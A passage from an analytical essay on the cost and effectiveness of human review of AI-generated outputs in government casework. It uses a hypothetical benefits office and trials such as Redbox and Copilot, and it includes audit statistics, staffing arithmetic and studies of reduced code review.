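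The simplest measure is how often reviewers change an output, but it is easy to misread. About 5% of the summaries here need changing, so a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly alters 1% of the correct summaries will change about 4% of the total. A colleague who changes 4% at random will have the same rate, but in 10,000 summaries she will catch only about 20 of the 500 errors and damage about 375 correct summaries. The Dutch regulator reasonably treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. A rate close to zero would be alarming here, because it would mean that reviewers were missing most of the errors.

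The regulator also wants organisations to count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. A sudden rise is a useful warning, but a low count means little when people can't see the summaries.

### What 300 clean summaries prove

An audit can measure the errors left after review directly. Suppose an auditor picks 300 approved summaries at random, compares each with the full file and finds no material error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

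(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is lower. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when no check finds an error, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean checks.

A rate just under 1% still allows nearly 100 wrong summaries a month in an office that produces 10,000. The rule also has conditions that are easy to break:

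- The auditor has to find every error in what she reads. If she finds only 60% of them, a clean sample puts the rate below about 1.7%.
- She has to choose the sample at random and stick with it. An office that drew new samples until one came up clean would have proved nothing.
- The limit applies to the whole pile and not to every group within it. If only 15 of the 300 files contain handwriting, a clean result leaves room for an error rate of up to 18% in files of that kind.
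- The result describes the model that wrote those summaries. After an upgrade, the office has to start again.

If the benefits office's reviewers catch 60% of errors, 2% of the summaries they approve are wrong. In a sample of 300, the auditor should expect to find about six errors, and her chance of finding none is about 0.2%. If she did find six, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. That range is wide, but few offices know their error rate even this precisely.

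### Two designs for the benefits office

The office could have its reviewers read every summary or only the 2,000 that the model marks as doubtful, which contain 300 of the 500 errors. The table assumes that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in whatever they read. It also includes two other options: reading 4,000 summaries marked by the model and, for comparison, reading 2,000 picked at random.

| What reviewers read | Errors in those summaries | Errors caught | Errors left in all 10,000 |
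|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 4,000 marked | 400 | 240 | 260 |
| 2,000 marked | 300 | 180 | 320 |
| 2,000 at random | 100 | 60 | 440 |

Reading only the 2,000 marked summaries takes a fifth of the time needed to read all 10,000, but leaves 120 more errors. To catch those, the office would have to read the remaining 8,000 summaries, or about 67 for each error. At ten minutes a summary, that is about eleven hours for each material error. Most people would probably accept eleven hours of work to stop a wrongful refusal that costs someone her rent, but fewer would accept it to stop a small underpayment that the office will correct the following month.

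The assumption of equal detection is doubtful, and it favours reading everything. If reviewers who had to read all 10,000 summaries became hurried and caught less than 36% of the errors, they would miss more than 320, and the office would do better to have them read only the marked summaries and catch 60% of the errors there. A rate that low is plausible, since the fairly perceptive reviewer described earlier, with a d′ of 2, caught only 32% once she had adjusted to how rare errors were. Errors are three times as common in the marked pile, and if she adjusted to that rate by the same rule, she would catch about 55% of the errors there. About 335 errors would then remain if she read only the marked pile, compared with 340 if she read everything, so on those assumptions reading the other four fifths of the summaries would achieve almost nothing.

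But selective reading can catch errors only in the marked summaries. If the office kept all its staff and spent five times as long on each marked summary, even perfect reviewers would miss the 200 errors in the unmarked pile.

The Dutch regulator suggests a partial remedy for this: mixing randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select with the ones it did. The office could add 300 unmarked summaries to the 2,000 marked ones without telling reviewers which are which. Reviewers could then no longer assume that every summary was suspect. If an auditor then checked the same 300 against the full files, she should find seven or eight errors, enough for the office to see that unmarked summaries contain errors too.

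### Who may choose

No formula can settle whether to accept 120 more errors in return for 8,000 fewer readings, partly because the office saves the time and the claimants bear the errors. Reviewers shouldn't have to make that choice by skimming when they fall behind. A supplier could also make the choice without anybody noticing. If an update changed the model's settings so that it marked 2,000 summaries instead of 4,000, the office would have less to read and about 60 more errors a month.

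In a 2024 article on "institutionalised distrust", Laux shifts attention from the individual reviewer to the institution around her. As Crick summarises it, the institution's competence, information, incentives and capacity determine whether oversight is substantive or ceremonial. Laux draws on democratic theory, in which terms of office are limited and courts can overrule officials because officials may not be able or well-meaning, and citizens can trust the government more as a result. He wants public bodies to apply the same distrust to the people who oversee AI, by justifying the arrangements publicly, testing how well the overseers perform and publishing the results. Green had already proposed that agencies show experimentally that their form of oversight works before they adopt it. Laux largely agrees, but cautions that it is easier to agree on what counts as preventing an injury than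 on what counts as a fair decision.

In the benefits office, this would mean that the senior official who answers for the system makes the choice. She would publish the office's own version of the table, with measured figures, and explain why she accepted the errors in the row she picked. Her budget benefits from the cheaper design, so she is hardly neutral, which is a reason to have outside auditors check the figures and to let ministers or Parliament overrule her. But the choice shouldn't go back to the reviewers on that account, because they have less control over the system than she does.

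The EU AI Act covers this only in part. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable users to be aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A supplier doesn't control an office's daily targets, for example. British data protection law might also limit the choice of review, because under the regulator's draft guidance, spot checks don't count as meaningful involvement. If caseworkers refused claims based on unmarked summaries without opening the files, those refusals could count as solely automated.

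Crick proposes controllability, authority and contestability as three tests of whether human involvement is substantive. Unless all three are met, he argues, a human in the loop can hide that an organisation has in practice handed the decision to the system. He thinks control depends on the whole arrangement, including what information reaches the responsible person and whether she has time to act on it, so an override button isn't enough. A reviewer in the benefits office who had the file, adequate time and a working way to reject a summary would largely meet the controllability test. She would also need the authority to reject summaries without being penalised, which the Polish staff seem to have lacked in practice.

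Neither of the office's designs helps the claimant contest a decision unless she learns what is in the summary. The office could send her the main facts before it decides: her savings, the date her tenancy began and a list of the documents it has taken into account. She would probably notice a wrong figure or a missing doctor's letter sooner than any reviewer. This check would also cover the unmarked summaries, and reviewers would spend time on it only when somebody replied. It would work badly for errors in the claimant's favour and for people who struggle to read or answer official letters.

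## Whether human review can keep up with the volume

A model can write a summary in under a minute, but nobody reads any faster than before. The time an office needs for review is

review hours = number of outputs × minutes per check / 60

At ten minutes a check, reviewing the 10,000 summaries in the hypothetical benefits office takes about 1,667 hours a month. If each employee has 145 hours available, the office needs 11 or 12 full-time staff for the checks. If they catch 300 of the 500 errors, they do about five and a half hours of checking for each error caught.

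Review gets harder to justify as the model improves. If the model made 100 errors a month and reviewers still caught 60%, the same 1,667 hours of review would catch only 60 errors, at about 28 hours each. Claimants would be better off, with 40 missed errors instead of 200, but a manager looking for savings would see a dozen reviewers who rarely find an error.

### When a fast draft saves time

For a single output, using a model saves time if

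time to write by hand > time to generate + time to check + average time to correct

The UK's Department for Education planned a tool to draft replies to outside correspondence. According to the plans, as reported in Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, the tool could cut drafting time from 30 minutes to one minute and might eventually handle 80% of the department's monthly queries. A member of staff must review each draft, so the time saved per reply is less than 29 minutes, and would be 19 minutes if checking and correcting took ten.

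Quick drafts can also increase the total work, because people ask for more of them. Suppose staff in the benefits office used to summarise only the 3,000 most complicated files, at 30 minutes each, which took 1,500 hours a month. If a model now summarises all 10,000 files, and each summary takes one minute to generate and ten to check, the office spends 1,833 hours a month. The extra summaries may still be worthwhile if they save caseworkers time later, but the office can't assume they will.

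Suppose that staff used to write all 10,000 summaries by hand, which took 5,000 hours a month, or about 34 people. With the model, the work takes 12 or 13 people. If managers plan around the one-minute figure and keep only five, those five have 725 hours a month, which leaves a little over three minutes to check each summary. They would have to cut the ten-minute check short, even though nobody told them to be careless.

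Governments are under pressure to count savings early. Laing (2024), in *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, presented the UK business department's AI tool, Redbox, in the context of the £5.5 billion in efficiency savings that departments had to find that year. Markson's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reported that the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". In the FedScoop opinion piece *The government’s AI efficiency numbers look good. That should worry you*, the company founder Jonathan Aberman argues that staff cuts in US agencies push the remaining employees to defer to AI rather than evaluate its output.

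### Time saved on some tasks and lost on others

The Department for Business and Trade tried out Redbox, a language model tool it had developed internally, from December 2024 to March 2025. The department's successor published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial*, in September 2026. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that the tool saved time on some tasks, such as producing research, but that others, such as analysing data, took longer. These results don't show how much of the extra time was spent on checking.

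In the department's separate trial of Microsoft's Copilot, staff who used it to make slides finished more than seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. Staff who used it to analyse data in Excel were slower and less accurate, although participants' diaries had suggested possible savings. The trial of 1,000 staff found no evidence that saving time had raised productivity, as Civil Service World reported in *Copilot* (2025). An office that sets its review budget from the savings staff report could therefore be cutting time it never saved.

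*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from a randomised trial. On a document task, people using generative AI worked 34% faster than the control group, and their work was 17% better. On a data task, they were no faster and their work was 12% worse. The benefits office's work is closer to the document task, so the trial supports using a model there, provided the quality holds up on files as messy as the office's.

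In another British test, one team wrote an evidence review for policy officials with AI and another team wrote one without it. The AI-assisted team spent 15 hours on the analysis, compared with 34 for the other team. But officials judged the AI-assisted first draft to be weaker, and revising it took 27.5 hours, compared with 18.25 for the other draft, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025). The AI-assisted review was still quicker over all the stages reported, taking about 91 hours compared with 118. With only one report on each side, the difference could be largely due to who wrote them.

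Having to review a draft can also slow down people who never use it. Columbia University's medical centre gave its clinicians AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians who used a draft replied 29.5% faster, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the tool arrived, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. The researchers think this is partly because clinicians have to read each draft and perhaps correct it.

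### Who ends up with the work

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang describe how generative AI moves work from the people who write documents to the experts who approve them. They work at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, where the government expects AI to help make up for a much smaller public service. They say an author used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft and a reviewer 20%, but the reviewer now does more than 80%. Someone with no expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting.

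Those percentages don't show that each report takes the reviewer longer. Suppose an author used to spend 40 hours on a report and a reviewer ten. If the author now needs two and a half hours, the reviewer's share rises to 80% even though she still spends ten. Her workload rises to 40 hours if the author uses the spare time to write three more reports. Tate and Yang say reviewers also have more to fix in each report. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

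They also worry about who will do the reviewing in future. Overloaded experts resign, and less experienced colleagues who trust the AI more readily may replace them. Organisations are also hiring fewer of the juniors who would have become experts. The evidence comes from a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

A much more detailed record comes from the software industry. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

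| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

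If the figures share a starting point, human reviewers left written comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before. But the number without a written human comment quadrupled, and the number with no human review at all rose to about nine times what it had been. The official target, completed pull requests, measured the gain in output but not these changes in review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old human review may have added little, or the automated reviewers may have made up for what people no longer read. Errors may also not have surfaced yet, since these measures miss many defects, and He and colleagues don't rule out that quality suffered. The study also covered a single company with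 unlimited budgets for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them.

A benefits office should not be too reassured by the flat figures. Faulty code often crashes or fails an automatic test, and a developer can restore the old version within minutes, but a letter that refuses a claim because of a misread bank statement looks like any other refusal.

Studies of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, also suggest that AI-written code gets little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to take less effort than reviewing other code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations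 in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion.

### Whether a human in the loop is affordable

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that he wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. The agents would have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would run without a human in the loop only on networks that the agency had analysed and isolated and was continuously monitoring.

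Rojas is right that a requirement offers little protection if an office doesn't have the staff to meet it. Such an office would do better to admit that most summaries go unread. Limiting an agent's privileges also works when nobody is paying attention, because an agent with no access to the payment system, for example, can't pay the wrong person.

However, his safeguards come from computer security and suit some errors much better than others. Monitoring can reveal that an agent opened a file it shouldn't have, but not that it read £6,500 as £16,500 in a file it was supposed to open. Monitoring also needs skilled staff. At the same event Kevin Walsh, who leads IT and cybersecurity work at the Government Accountability Office, said the government was "over its skis" and did not have enough oversight or ability to understand what the technology was doing.

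Other officials insist on keeping a person involved. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported humans in the loop at the conference and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. In Australia, Joshua Pope, technology chief of the Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, calls the ability to check and verify at every step "non-negotiable". He was thinking of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

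Pope's own agents don't show that this is possible for casework. According to iTnews' *How the Fair Work Commission safely deployed Agentic AI in weeks*, which reads rather like an advertisement for the supplier, the agents do jobs such as checking the video equipment in 59 hearing rooms. If an agent wrongly reports a broken screen, someone can go and check it. The commission's overall workload was due to rise by more than 70% in three years, and the people who bring disputes increasingly use generative AI themselves, which also adds to the amount there is to read.

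A third position is to use AI only where the office has the resources to check its output. Tate and Yang come close to this when they say that organisations must design oversight in and budget for it. Meeting notes are a good candidate because the official who was there can often correct them from memory. This applies to the social workers who check notes of their own visits, and to UK probation officers, who use a transcription tool that their managers expect to save about 450,000 hours a year, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*.

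This seems the most sensible of the three, but it has a drawback that its supporters tend to leave out. With five people and a ten-minute check, the benefits office can handle about 4,000 summaries a month. If it doesn't use the model for the other 6,000 files, staff must process them by hand, and the people who used to do that have gone. Claimants then wait longer for money they need for rent. The rule works much better before an office cuts its staff than after, and an office that has already cut them may have no option that is both quick and careful.

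### Cheaper ways to check

A second model can check summaries with almost no staff time. The Department for Business and Trade has moved in this direction. Its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026) reports that Redbox has become DBT Assist, which includes a "Submissions Checker" for quality assurance.

A second model adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose three models each read the 10,000 files and judge whether the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and each is wrong in 500. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only about 73 files. But if 300 of the errors come from bad scans that all three misread, a majority will be wrong in about 310. All three models would agree on those 300, so reviewers could not find the errors by looking for disagreement.

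The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Moran and Whiting found that models tend to fail on the same questions. The UK's Department for Transport has a tool that uses voting to sort the public's consultation responses into themes, assigning a response to a theme only if most of the models agree. The tool was still systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The developers had warned that a language model might do worse on poor English or slang. Voting can't remove that weakness if all the models share it, but someone would have to compare the models' individual answers to confirm that this caused the lower accuracy.

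The same tool's developers put their "scarce human resources" into checking the list of themes, which is short and affects how the models sort every response. The benefits office could similarly have an expert check the instruction that tells the model what to put in a summary, or the rates it uses in letters. One correction there would fix thousands of outputs, but it would not fix a figure that the model misreads in a single file.

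Ordinary software can check some of those figures. A program can look up each amount and date in the text of the file and block any summary that contains one missing from the file. It can also look up each cited book in a library catalogue, which would have caught the invented one in Deloitte's Australian report. It doesn't share the model's tendencies to error, and it doesn't get tired. But it will pass £16,500 if the scanning software misread the statement, or if the figure is in the file but belongs to the claimant's brother.

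Auditing 300 summaries a month, at half an hour each, takes 150 hours, or about one full-time post instead of 11 or 12. The audit measures how many errors get through but corrects only the few in the sample.

Review after the event catches more of these errors, but late. The benefits office produces about 480 summaries each working day. If an update made the model misread savings in 2% of files and staff noticed after ten working days, about 95 claimants would already have a wrong figure in their summaries. If the error only led the office to send the wrong routine form, it can apologise and send another. If the office refused them benefits, some may already owe rent, and paying them later won't undo all the harm.

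### When agents act before anyone reads

A person approves an AI-written draft before anything happens, but an AI agent can change a record, send a letter and close the case before anyone reviews its work. Review can then find and repair errors but can no longer prevent them.

If an agent takes 20 steps on each of the 10,000 files, having a person approve every step takes about 3,333 hours a month, even at one minute a step. That is twice the time needed to read the summaries. Errors also add up across steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 82% of cases get through all 20 without an error. In practice the steps depend on one another, and an early mistake can make later steps look reasonable because the agent is working from a record it has already got wrong.

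Code from people who run many AI agents seems to get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but less than 30% of those from people who operated fleets of agents. The share for these people was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of the gap reflects who they are. For AI-written changes in general, the gap was about eight percentage points and disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

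The office could instead sort actions by whether it can undo them. An agent might search files, request a missing document and prepare a letter on its own, while a person approves any refusal, payment or deletion. That keeps the number of approvals manageable, but it works only if the person approving a refusal looks at the file rather than relying on the agent's account of its 20 steps. A log kept by ordinary software is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own account, although it won't show whether the agent understood what it read.

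If the agent sends refusals itself, British data protection law would probably treat them as solely automated decisions, however closely staff monitor the network, and claimants could insist on human intervention. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 claims end in refusal, one in ten refused claimants objects, and a proper reconsideration takes an hour. The office would need only 300 hours a month, less than a fifth of the time needed to check every summary. But nobody would have read the other 2,700 refusals, including those of claimants who had a good case and didn't know it.
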